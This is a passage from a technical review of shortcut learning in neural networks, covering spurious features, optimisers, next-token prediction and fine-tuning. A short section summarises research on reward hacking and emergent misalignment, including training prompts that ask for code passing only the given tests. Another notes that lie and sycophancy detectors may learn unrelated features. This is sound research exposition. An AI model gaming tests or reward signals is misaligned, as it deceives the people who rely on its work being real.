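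A model with fewer parameters can't memorise as much, but it may still misclassify the counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues found that small models had an advantage only when rare groups received extra weight. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size, so preventing memorisation wasn't enough.

Mild weight decay shouldn't help much either, because it favours small weights, and when noise inputs are plentiful, the shortcut plus memorisation needs smaller weights than the rule. Puli and colleagues still found shortcut dependence in their linear task with such a penalty. A strong penalty can stop the model from memorising counterexamples, so their residuals stay large. In Sagawa and colleagues' large models, stronger regularisation reduced worst-group error and raised average error somewhat, but the training also counted the rare groups more heavily. Stronger regularisation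 made little difference in small models, which had little capacity to memorise.

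## What the network stores: both features, and which one it uses

A network that misclassifies new photographs of waterbirds on land may never have learned to recognise the birds, or it may have learned to recognise them but still base its answer on the background. Worst-group accuracy is not enough to distinguish these cases, because the output depends on the background shortcut in both.

A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called activations (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and its last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If no set of weights would separate waterbirds from landbirds regardless of background, the last layer can't apply the robust rule. If such weights exist but the last layer uses others, the network has learned the rule but doesn't use it.

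Some theory predicts that the network never learns the rule. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that quickly learns the shortcut while its weights for the robust feature barely move from their starting values. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem gives a similar result when counterexamples are very rare. On the standard datasets, however, trained networks usually do store the rule.

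### Retraining the last layer

The first strong evidence came from Kirichenko and colleagues, who replaced the last layer and left everything else alone. Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, works like this:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take held-out examples and discard some from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
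4. Compute the frozen network's activations on these examples and fit a new last layer to them with logistic regression. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes unhelpful ones to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The table shows results on four datasets. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is that a sentence with a word like "never" often contradicts the other sentence.

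| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new layer can only recombine what the frozen layers compute, so those layers must already have encoded the information it uses. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on the large groups that dominate the average. The original Waterbirds network also relied partly on the rule, since it classified 74.9% of its worst group correctly.

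Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed for robustness produce better activations. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six datasets, none of the robust methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after this retraining. The robust methods' advantage seems to come mostly from a better last layer.

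### How much of the rule comes from the biased data?

Most of these networks had already trained on other data, which makes the results harder to interpret. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, and fitted a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds images. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy. Training the other layers on the biased Waterbirds data before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. A larger network, whose earlier training data included many of the same kinds of bird, reached 94.0% without this step and 94.3% with it.

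So the Waterbirds result mainly shows that biased training doesn't destroy a representation the network already has, and is much weaker evidence that biased training creates one. Even after retraining, a ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on a set of satellite images. On CelebA it came much closer to the pretrained networks, and biased training improved the activations of every pretrained network tested there.

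Kirichenko and colleagues found better evidence by training networks from scratch on stacked pairs of images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom image was the rule. At r = 0.95 and r = 0.99, a classifier fitted to these networks' activations recovered the rule almost as accurately as a network trained with the top image blacked out.

At r = 1, every network scored 0% on its worst group. The rule was still easy to recover when the bottom image showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress, but not when it showed a car or a truck. We would roughly expect this from gradient starvation, since a network may learn a usable amount of an easy rule before the rule's gradient fades, but learns little of a hard one.

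Retraining only the last layer has limits on large photograph collections too. When an object's shape and texture conflict, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 follows the shape in only 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Separate neurons for the shortcut and the rule

In small networks we can see where each feature is stored. Each hidden neuron in Qiu and colleagues' parity and staircase networks has one weight per input. Some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut's inputs early in training, and nearly all of them kept those weights to the end. The rule emerged later, in neurons that had not developed large shortcut weights early on. In a four-layer network, the rule's neurons in each layer took their input mainly from the rule's neurons in the layer below.

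One of the paper's lemmas suggests why, for parities, the shortcut's neurons don't switch to the rule. Suppose a neuron's weights on the shortcut's inputs are so large that those inputs alone determine whether it is active. The gradient on one of its rule weights then depends on the average product of the rule's other inputs, over examples selected without regard to those other inputs. That average is zero, so the gradient does not move the neuron towards the rule. The lemma also implies that a very small network could run out of neurons for the rule.

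LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their XOR simulations. Neurons with large weights on the rule had small weights on the shortcut, and vice versa. More neurons learned the rule when counterexamples were more common.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. They found 135 neurons with sizeable weights for the bird, 72 for the background and only six for both, and concluded that the network had separated the features. But random selections of 135 and 72 neurons from the 1,622 that had sizeable weights before retraining would also share about six. On CelebA, 12 neurons were shared, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The small overlap may therefore only reflect how few neurons each retrained layer used.

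Separation may also require that the shortcut and the rule use different inputs. In Chou and Hoang's transformers, where the shortcut was part of the rule, attention moved away from the shortcut as the network learned the rule.

### Why the shortcut stays

Qiu and colleagues found that whether a network keeps the shortcut after learning the rule perfectly depends on r. When r was high, a classifier could still recover the shortcut from the activations long after the network had learned the rule, even with regularisation. When r was about 0.6, the shortcut faded as the network came to rely on the rule.

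The two-input model shows why a shortcut can remain useful. If the rule contributes a to the margin and the shortcut contributes b, the average loss is

$$L(a,b) = r\,\log\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right) + (1-r)\,\log\left(1+e^{-(a-b)}\right).$$

For a given a, the best b is again where the two groups' pushes on the shortcut cancel. When r = 0.9, the best b is 2.20 before the network has learned any of the rule (a = 0), and 1.16 once the rule contributes 3. The margins are then 4.16 on shortcut-consistent examples and 1.84 on counterexamples, so the network classifies both groups correctly. The residuals are 0.015 and 0.138, and multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.014 for each group. Removing the shortcut would lower the total loss on the counterexamples, but it would raise the total loss on the other 90% of the data by more.

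As long as a is finite, the shortcut can still reduce the loss, so its best weight, b, stays above zero. At r = 0.6, the best b falls from 0.41 to 0.21 over the same range of a. This decline matches the direction of the fading, though the loss measures the network's output, not what a classifier could recover from the activations.

The leftover shortcut causes no errors when the bird is clearly visible. But if reeds hide most of a landbird standing by a lake, the bird might contribute only 1 to the margin instead of 3. With b = 1.16, the margin is then 1 − 1.16 = −0.16, and the network misclassifies the bird as a waterbird.

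### What retraining changes

With balanced data, r is 0.5 and the best b is zero, however confident the network is in the rule. Retraining should therefore shrink the output weights of the shortcut's neurons, and it did in Qiu and colleagues' parity networks:

| Last layer | Mean weight, rule's neurons | Mean weight, shortcut's neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
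| Retrained on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |

The staircase networks showed the same pattern, with the ratio rising from 1.79 to 17 after retraining on balanced data.

The middle row is more puzzling. If r hasn't changed, the best shortcut weight shouldn't change either, yet several studies reported that retraining on biased data also improved robustness. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Their measurements didn't support their first hypothesis, that each class's activations collapse to a single point on the training data but not on new data, and that gradient descent then finds a better max-margin classifier on the new data. The activations didn't collapse within the usual training time, and the retrained layer was still far from the max-margin solution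 after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then varied the balance of the training data and the held-out data separately. The rare groups ranged from 5% of the size of the common ones to the same size. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it made results worse when the held-out data were less balanced. They attribute the earlier successes to hidden balancing, such as equalising the classes or giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

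This agrees with the two-margin loss, but not obviously with the middle row of the table. Regularisation may explain the difference. Hill and colleagues retrained without an explicit penalty, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe retraining on biased data with a heavy penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Such a penalty could remove small shortcut weights that an unpenalised fit would keep.

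### Easy features take up more of the activations

A new last layer can also favor the shortcut because of the activations it is trained on. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to predict two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

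Learning order is part of the reason. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A hard feature can also be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over patterns that a simple measurement misses. Counting all these patterns closed the gap when the network learned the hard feature first, but not when it learned both together. The easy feature's variance kept growing after the network had learned it, most noticeably while accuracy on the hard feature was improving.

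The bias has exceptions. In some ResNets, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in the representations than its colour did, although colour was easier to learn. These networks were also trained to output every feature, so neither feature was a shortcut for the other.

The variance matters because a penalty on the squared weights favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make this explicit. If λ_k is the variance of the activations along direction k, and v_k is the typical size of that direction's contribution to the output, the squared length of the weights is

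$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A feature with ten times the variance of another can make the same contribution to the output with a tenth of the squared weight. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance, and it requires no group labels.

The paper tests this on linear data like Bayat and colleagues', where ordinary training relies heavily on the shortcut. With r = 0.9, more noise inputs than training examples, and little noise in the rule, its theorem for whitened data gives contributions of 0.97 from the rule and 0.02 from the shortcut. If the noise in each feature were as large as its signal, the formula would give 0.40 and 0.24, so whitening removes the advantage of size but not the shortcut's real predictive value. Holstege and colleagues also found that whitening improved robustness on standard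 benchmarks and could improve deep feature reweighting.

### Decodable or used?

Being able to decode a feature from a network does not show that the network uses it. In the experiments with easy and hard features, a linear classifier recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. In trained Waterbirds networks, the background is about as easy to decode as the bird, with a worst-group accuracy of about 91% in one of Izmailov and colleagues' experiments.

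Removing the shortcut from the input is a more direct test, but it can mislead too. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a blank space where a digit used to be may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network could therefore still be using the shortcut even after the digit is removed.

Under the stricter standard that Lampinen and colleagues favour, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if the feature can be reliably decoded from it and changing the pattern changes the output as expected. The 2024 study applied this test to one of its networks. The researchers computed the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Moving along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the hard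 one. Moving along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, except when the change was extremely large, and much smaller changes were enough to reverse them. The hard feature fully controlled its own output even though it accounted for a small share of the variance.

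## How learning rate, batch size and optimiser shift the balance

A large network can fit a biased training set by learning the rule, or by using the shortcut and memorising the counterexamples. Both bring the training loss close to zero, so which one the network learns depends on the path training takes. With tiny steps on the full dataset, the data and the starting weights determine that path. Larger steps can overshoot, small random batches add noise to each step, and some optimisers rescale the gradient.

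### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained the same networks on the same data at different learning rates. In most experiments, they kept the learning rate constant and trained until each network classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data where the shortcut carried no information. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates.

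| Dataset | r | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 0.9 | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.975 | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | 0.975 | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

In Double MNIST, a dim digit sets the label and a brighter digit beside it is the shortcut. In MNIST-CIFAR, a small photograph sets the label and a digit is the shortcut. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. On Colored MNIST, the learning rate mattered more for larger networks. Larger networks can memorise more, so this result fits the researchers' view that a small learning rate lets a network keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

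The learning rate seems to matter most early in training. On CIFAR-10 with no added shortcut, a network did about as well when the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 by step 1,000 as when it stayed at 0.1.

Other settings had similar effects. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% across batch sizes and from 68% to 91% across values of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Some of these effects may have the same cause, since higher momentum, like a higher learning rate, makes steps larger. With a steady gradient, a momentum of 0.99, the highest value tested, eventually makes each step about 100 times as large as it would be without momentum.

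### What confident errors do to the gradient

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network's outputs grow quickly, so while the network still relies on the shortcut, it makes very confident errors on counterexamples, and these errors come to dominate the loss. If we multiply all outputs by k, the loss on a counterexample grows in proportion to k, while the loss on a shortcut-consistent example shrinks like e^(−αk), where α is its original margin.

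A second result concerns where the gradient goes. It makes four assumptions:

- The output is a sum of a rule part, a shortcut part and a remainder, each from its own subnetwork.
- The network's predictions follow the shortcut.
- The rule's subnetwork has converged, so small changes to its parameters don't alter its preference between the two labels on counterexamples.
- The output scale k grows without limit.

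On counterexamples, only the shortcut's subnetwork then receives a gradient, which is proportional to k. On shortcut-consistent examples, both subnetworks' gradients shrink like k·e^(−αk). The ratio of the shortcut subnetwork's total gradient to the rule subnetwork's therefore grows like e^(αk).

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, because it rules out any gradient from counterexamples to the rule. Without it, both subnetworks could receive gradients proportional to k. The argument therefore explains how a network might lose a shortcut, but not how it learns the rule. Qiu and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption, that the shortcut's part is stable. Barsbey and colleagues base their assumption on a ResNet-18 trained at a high learning rate. After about ten steps, nearly all the neurons that responded more to digits than to colours kept that preference, while many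 colour neurons lost theirs.

The two-input model also separates weakening the shortcut from learning the rule. Suppose r = 0.975 and a large step doubles the shortcut's margin from its best value:

| Shortcut's margin | Contribution, shortcut-consistent | Contribution, counterexamples | Push on shortcut | Push on rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.66 | 0.0244 | 0.0244 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 7.33 | 0.0006 | 0.0250 | −0.024 | 0.026 |

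After the overshoot, nearly all of the gradient comes from counterexamples, but the size of their contribution has hardly changed, because a residual can't exceed 1. The shortcut now gets a strong push downward, while the push on the rule has almost halved.

Repeated swings in the shortcut's weight don't help much either. If the weight goes up and down without drifting, the two groups' contributions must be equal on average. The counterexamples can contribute at most 1 − r, so the average push on the rule is at most 2(1 − r), or 0.050. In this model, reweighting the examples therefore barely speeds up learning of the rule, though a larger learning rate still moves the rule's weight further at each step. In a deep network, large steps might also break up shortcut detectors or disrupt memorisation, but the model doesn't include these effects.

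The main evidence for the proposed mechanism is that test accuracy correlates strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from counterexamples during training. Larger steps could cause both, so the correlation doesn't show that the confident errors affect accuracy.

The researchers also tested a suggestion by Puli and colleagues that large learning rates help by keeping margins more equal. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, the average losses of the two groups were closer at low learning rates, which is evidence against that explanation.

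### Adam and equal step sizes

The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Parameters with small gradients can therefore move almost as fast as those with large ones. *The Rich and the Simple* compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches and doesn't rescale the gradient.

The earlier example of an eight-term staircase with a single-input shortcut at r = 0.9 comes from this paper. The researchers trained small networks on 10,000 strings of 50 values for up to 80,000 passes. They measured decodability as a correlation, with 0 being chance and 1 perfect. The table compares the optimisers at similar training losses for two ways of choosing the starting weights.

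| Starting weights | Optimiser | Test accuracy | Rule decodability | Shortcut decodability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | SGD | 89.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Normal | Adam | 97.9% | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Uniform | SGD | 95.6% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | Adam | 97.3% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Adam did better in both cases, but its advantage depended heavily on the starting weights. With a nine-term rule and uniform starting weights, SGD scored 83.5% and Adam 94.2%. The shortcut alone would score 90% on test strings with the same bias as the training strings, so the SGD network had probably also fitted details of individual strings.

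The paper explains the difference using *sign descent*, a simplified form of Adam in which every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount at each step. In its theoretical example, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. One coordinate separates the classes fairly well, and the second helps only if the boundary is bent. Gradient descent turns every neuron towards the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. With sign descent, some neurons use both coordinates and the boundary bends.

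The main proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss. With a linear loss, every example has equal weight in the gradient throughout training, so neither saturation nor gradient balance can explain the difference.

In the linear model with a shortcut of size 10 and no exceptions, the equal steps of sign descent give the rule 1/11 of the output, compared with 1/101 under gradient descent. Equal steps also help when there are exceptions. In the two-input model at r = 0.95, the push on the rule falls to 19% of its initial strength once the network has learned the shortcut. Gradient descent then learns the rule more slowly, but sign descent continues at full speed because the push is still positive.

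Adam only approximates sign descent. Noise from random batches increases Adam's estimate of a gradient's size, which shortens the steps for parameters with a weak but steady signal. Consistent with this, Adam learned a straighter boundary with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

The results on images were mixed. When digits were the shortcut for telling cars from trucks at r = 0.95, a ResNet-18 had a worst-group accuracy of 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these to 71.0% and 84.7%. Adam improved the features the network learned, but the network still relied mostly on the digits before retraining.

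The learning rate may explain part of this gap. SGD started at a rate of 0.001, the lowest that Barsbey and colleagues tried for a ResNet-18 on a similar ten-class dataset. In their experiments on that dataset, changing only the learning rate changed accuracy by 21 points.

### When equal speeds help the shortcut

Learning features at equal speeds should help a model learn the rule only if it would otherwise learn the shortcut faster. *To Use or not to Use Muon* tests this by comparing SGD with Muon, an optimiser that roughly equalises these speeds, on handwritten digits. Each training image has an added pixel whose position reveals the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The paper attributes this to SGD favouring the stronger feature, which is the digit when the pixel is faint.

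In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained models with different optimisers on Colored MNIST at r = 0.99, where colour is the stronger feature. All the optimisers were nearly perfect on shortcut-consistent examples, but Muon did better on counterexamples, especially early in training. Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum, took much longer to improve on them. It moves every parameter equally but can still learn some features faster than others, since a feature can depend on many parameters at once. In the paper's linear theory, Muon's advantage is temporary because gradient descent eventually reaches the same solution.

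### Small batches as a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* gives batch size a different role. Its game assumes square loss and a network that already has separate subnetworks for the rule and the shortcut. Each example mainly changes one subnetwork, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Examples tend to switch to the subnetwork that gives the higher payoff, and sometimes switch at random.

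Let w₁ and w₂ measure how much training the rule's and the shortcut's subnetworks have had, and let γ measure how much a push on one affects the other. The payoffs are:

| Example pushes for | Update trains the rule | Update trains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 + γw₂ − w₁ | −γ(1 + γw₂ − w₁) |
| Shortcut | γ(1 − w₂ − γw₁) | 1 − w₂ − γw₁ |

The paper's simulations start with w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4. If γ = 0.5, an update that trains the rule contributes 1.18 to an example that pushes the model towards the rule, and an update that trains the shortcut contributes −0.59. For an example that pushes the model towards the shortcut, these updates contribute 0.30 and 0.59 respectively.

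When every step uses the full dataset, pushing for the rule has the higher payoff only if at least 57% of examples already do so. The paper proves that the shortcut wins in the long run in this full-batch case. With batches of one, each example is paired only with its own kind of update, so the rule wins, with a payoff of 1.18 against 0.59 for the shortcut.

It is less clear that this explains the effect of ordinary batches. In the paper's formulas, batching changes the average payoffs only if some batches contain just one kind of example. If 10% of examples push training towards the rule, only about one in 700,000 batches of 128 contains none of them. The theorem still predicts that the rule wins, but it assumes a large enough dataset, unlimited time and a rate of random switching that approaches zero. It doesn't show whether the rule would win within a normal training run.

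The full-batch result also holds only if the shortcut's lead is limited. (The theorem states this condition with the difference reversed, but the proof uses the correct version.) In the example above, the prediction reverses once w₂ exceeds about 0.57, because the examples that the shortcut fits then have little loss left to reduce.

The experiments used two-class Colored MNIST at r = 0.9. Full-batch training and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy and near-zero loss. On test data with the same bias, the full-batch network scored 97.10% and the small-batch network 98.06%. Colour alone would score 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits. Even if every error was on a counterexample, the full-batch network classified about 71% of counterexamples correctly and the small-batch network about 81%.

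The gradients of individual examples separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training. The paper also found that models relied less on the shortcut when trained with smaller batches. These results support an effect of batch size but do not show that the game causes it, because smaller batches also allow many more steps per pass through the data.

Random batches don't guarantee that a network learns the rule, since LaBonte and Muthukumar proved their suppression result for SGD.

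### Where the accounts differ

These explanations make different predictions for training sets without counterexamples. Under the confident-error account, a large learning rate shouldn't help there, because a network that follows the shortcut makes no errors. Equal step sizes could still help. *The Rich and the Simple* tests such a case, in which a coloured patch always matched the label in training. When the patch colours were reversed at test, SGD scored 66.6% and Adam 86%, after training to the same loss. At least in this task, Adam's advantage didn't depend on counterexamples.

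The accounts also differ on batch noise, which favours the rule in the game but makes Adam less like sign descent. Full-batch training with a large learning rate would also help distinguish them. Its steps can overshoot, so the confident-error account predicts that the network will lose the shortcut, while the game generally predicts that it will rely on the shortcut.

All three main studies control for training progress to some extent, using training accuracy or loss. Barsbey and colleagues also trained networks until the loss was below 0.00001, and test accuracy hardly changed after the networks had fitted all the training examples. The networks with low learning rates are therefore unlikely to have just needed more time. None of these controls equalises the number of steps or the distance the weights move, so we can't tell from them which part of a setting matters.

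Evidence from larger models is weaker. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer on CelebA, and its worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates. On ImageNet, they found that networks trained at higher learning rates relied less on backgrounds, but they inferred this from estimates of each pixel's influence, not from tests on known counterexamples.

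With pretrained networks, switching from SGD to Adam raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA, both within the variation between runs. Worst-group accuracy rose much more on text, from 54.4% to 67.2% on MultiNLI and from 43.7% to 69.6% on CivilComments. But on CivilComments, Adam also raised accuracy averaged equally over groups from 73.0% to 83.7%, and the researchers tried only one SGD learning rate on text. SGD may therefore have trained the language model poorly in general, rather than favouring the shortcut in particular.

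## The same dynamics in language models

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. One training text therefore contains many prediction tasks, each with its own loss and residual. If a shortcut fits most of the tokens in an answer, the network has to learn the rule from the few that remain.

### Next-token training and lost supervision

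Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a path-finding task around this problem. Each graph has several separate paths leading away from a start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and gives the start and a goal, which is the last node of one path. The network has to write out the path from start to goal.

Suppose the start is node 4, the goal is node 9, and the paths are 4→7→1→9 and 4→2→8→5. To choose 7 rather than 2 as the first step, the network can search backwards from the goal. The edge into 9 comes from 1, and the edge into 1 comes from 7. The same search would also give the rest of the path. But in ordinary training, known as *teacher forcing*, the network receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. After 7, it only has to find the edge that starts at 7 and copy the node at its other end.

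Once the network copies reliably, the residuals on the later nodes are close to zero, so those nodes provide almost no gradient for learning to search. The first node still has a large residual. With two paths, a network that guesses gives the correct first node a probability of 0.5, which leaves a residual of 0.5. But a partly correct search predicts the first node no better than guessing does, much as nine inputs of a ten-input parity give no information about the label.

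Bachmann and Nagarajan estimate the difficulty of the search by counting combinations. If the network had 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 sequences for the one that works. They acknowledge that this may overstate the difficulty for path-finding, which repeats a single operation. A network biased toward reusing operations would have only 10 to try.

The researchers trained networks with two architectures, Transformer and Mamba, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs with d paths, accuracy was about 1/d. The networks had memorised the first nodes of the training answers, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes. When given a random first node, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

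Two changes to training helped. The first replaced the earlier answer tokens with dummy tokens, so the network could not copy them. Most networks then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs networks learned the task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal. The second reversed the answer, so that the network wrote the path from goal to start, and even networks trained from scratch succeeded. The dummy-token result is better evidence for lost supervision, because the network still had to produce the hard node first. Reversal makes every step a simple lookup, so its success confirms only that the first step was the obstacle.

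### Is copying the whole cause?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, repeated the task with new graphs in every batch. Small Transformers still failed after 100 million examples, even on graphs with nine nodes, so memorisation can't be the only cause. But minor changes made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing, at least on small graphs. One change was to randomly mask or replace some of the earlier answer tokens. If the network must predict node 1 without node 7 in its input, it has to do part of the backward search that the first step requires.

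Frydenlund concludes that the network needs such intermediate tasks, and that preventing copying isn't necessary in itself. This narrows Bachmann and Nagarajan's general claim about next-token training, but is consistent with their view that the later nodes would otherwise have taught the network to search.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several future tokens at once, using separate outputs, instead of only the next token. On graphs with two five-node paths, ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Predicting one extra token gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples.

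They also tested binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and copying can't determine the next step. Ordinary training now improved with more data, as we would expect if copying had been part of the problem. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so it must also help in some other way. On the logic task 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven predicted tokens.

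Their theory suggests another cause. In a simplified two-layer Transformer, the first layer should attend to the goal and the second should find the edge leading to it. Before training, the second layer averages equally over all ten positions in the prompt. The node the network must predict is somewhere in the edge list but never at the position where the prompt states the goal. The gradient of the ordinary loss therefore lowers the first layer's attention to that position, although the solution requires more. Adding an output that predicts the goal raises this attention. Since the theorem describes an untrained network, the gradient can point the wrong way before the network has learned to copy anything.

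Other remedies also give the model information about later tokens earlier. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts future subgoals into the training text. Such remedies may weaken next-token prediction itself, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods with extra token predictions consistently made it worse.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument beyond graphs to simple creative tasks, such as writing two siblings followed by their parent. The natural plan is to choose the parent first, but a network can learn to infer the parent from the siblings that come before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether ordinary text generation has the same problem.

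### Feature strength in fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already computes many features, so which one the classifier relies on depends partly on earlier training. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. Language and domain (code or prose) each predicted the label perfectly (r = 1). On Spanish prose and English code, where the two features disagree, the model classified by language.

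The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including tone, formality, lying and sycophancy, in 1,326 contests. A single number per feature, its *strength*, predicted most of the outcomes. The difference between two strengths estimates the classifier's average log-odds in favour of the stronger feature, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. Strengths fitted without a pair predicted its winner 92.4% of the time.

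Strength resembles availability, but the two may not be the same. For linear classifiers trained on the network's activations, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activations. For fine-tuned networks, this relationship was much weaker. In some cases, which feature was learned also depended on how the features were paired. The fine-tuned classifier learned mood when one class contained confident, happy texts and the other hedged, sad texts, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident, sad texts and hedged, happy texts.

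Lying, sycophancy and other safety-relevant features were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other property that its training examples share. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but barely affected the linear ones.

These results are consistent with gradient starvation, but the researchers measured only the trained classifiers' outputs. A network that learned both features but weighted one more heavily would produce the same results.

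### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also keep a network from learning something. In 2025, Tan and colleagues, and separately Wichers and colleagues, proposed *inoculation prompting*, in which the prompt during fine-tuning explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour that the training answers contain. The researchers remove the request at test time.

In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. After the instruction was removed, the network wrote in capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Wichers and colleagues used it against reward hacking, with training prompts that asked for code that passes only the given tests.

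The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the network less. Suppose the network would begin an answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The residual on that choice falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the gradient towards Spanish is about 20 times weaker. In effect, the instruction deliberately starves the unwanted feature of gradient, while the capitals, which are as surprising as before, keep theirs.

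Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better as inoculation if they drew out the behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning, as this explanation predicts. But the network might instead learn the behaviour in full and tie it to the instruction, so that removing the instruction switches it off. Training with the same irrelevant instruction in every example would help to tell these explanations apart. The instruction would leave the residuals high, so under the first explanation it should have no benefit. Under the second, removing it should still weaken the unwanted behaviour, along with some of the wanted behaviour, which the network could also tie to the instruction.

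### When every answer earns the same reward

In reinforcement learning, the network writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Answer i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

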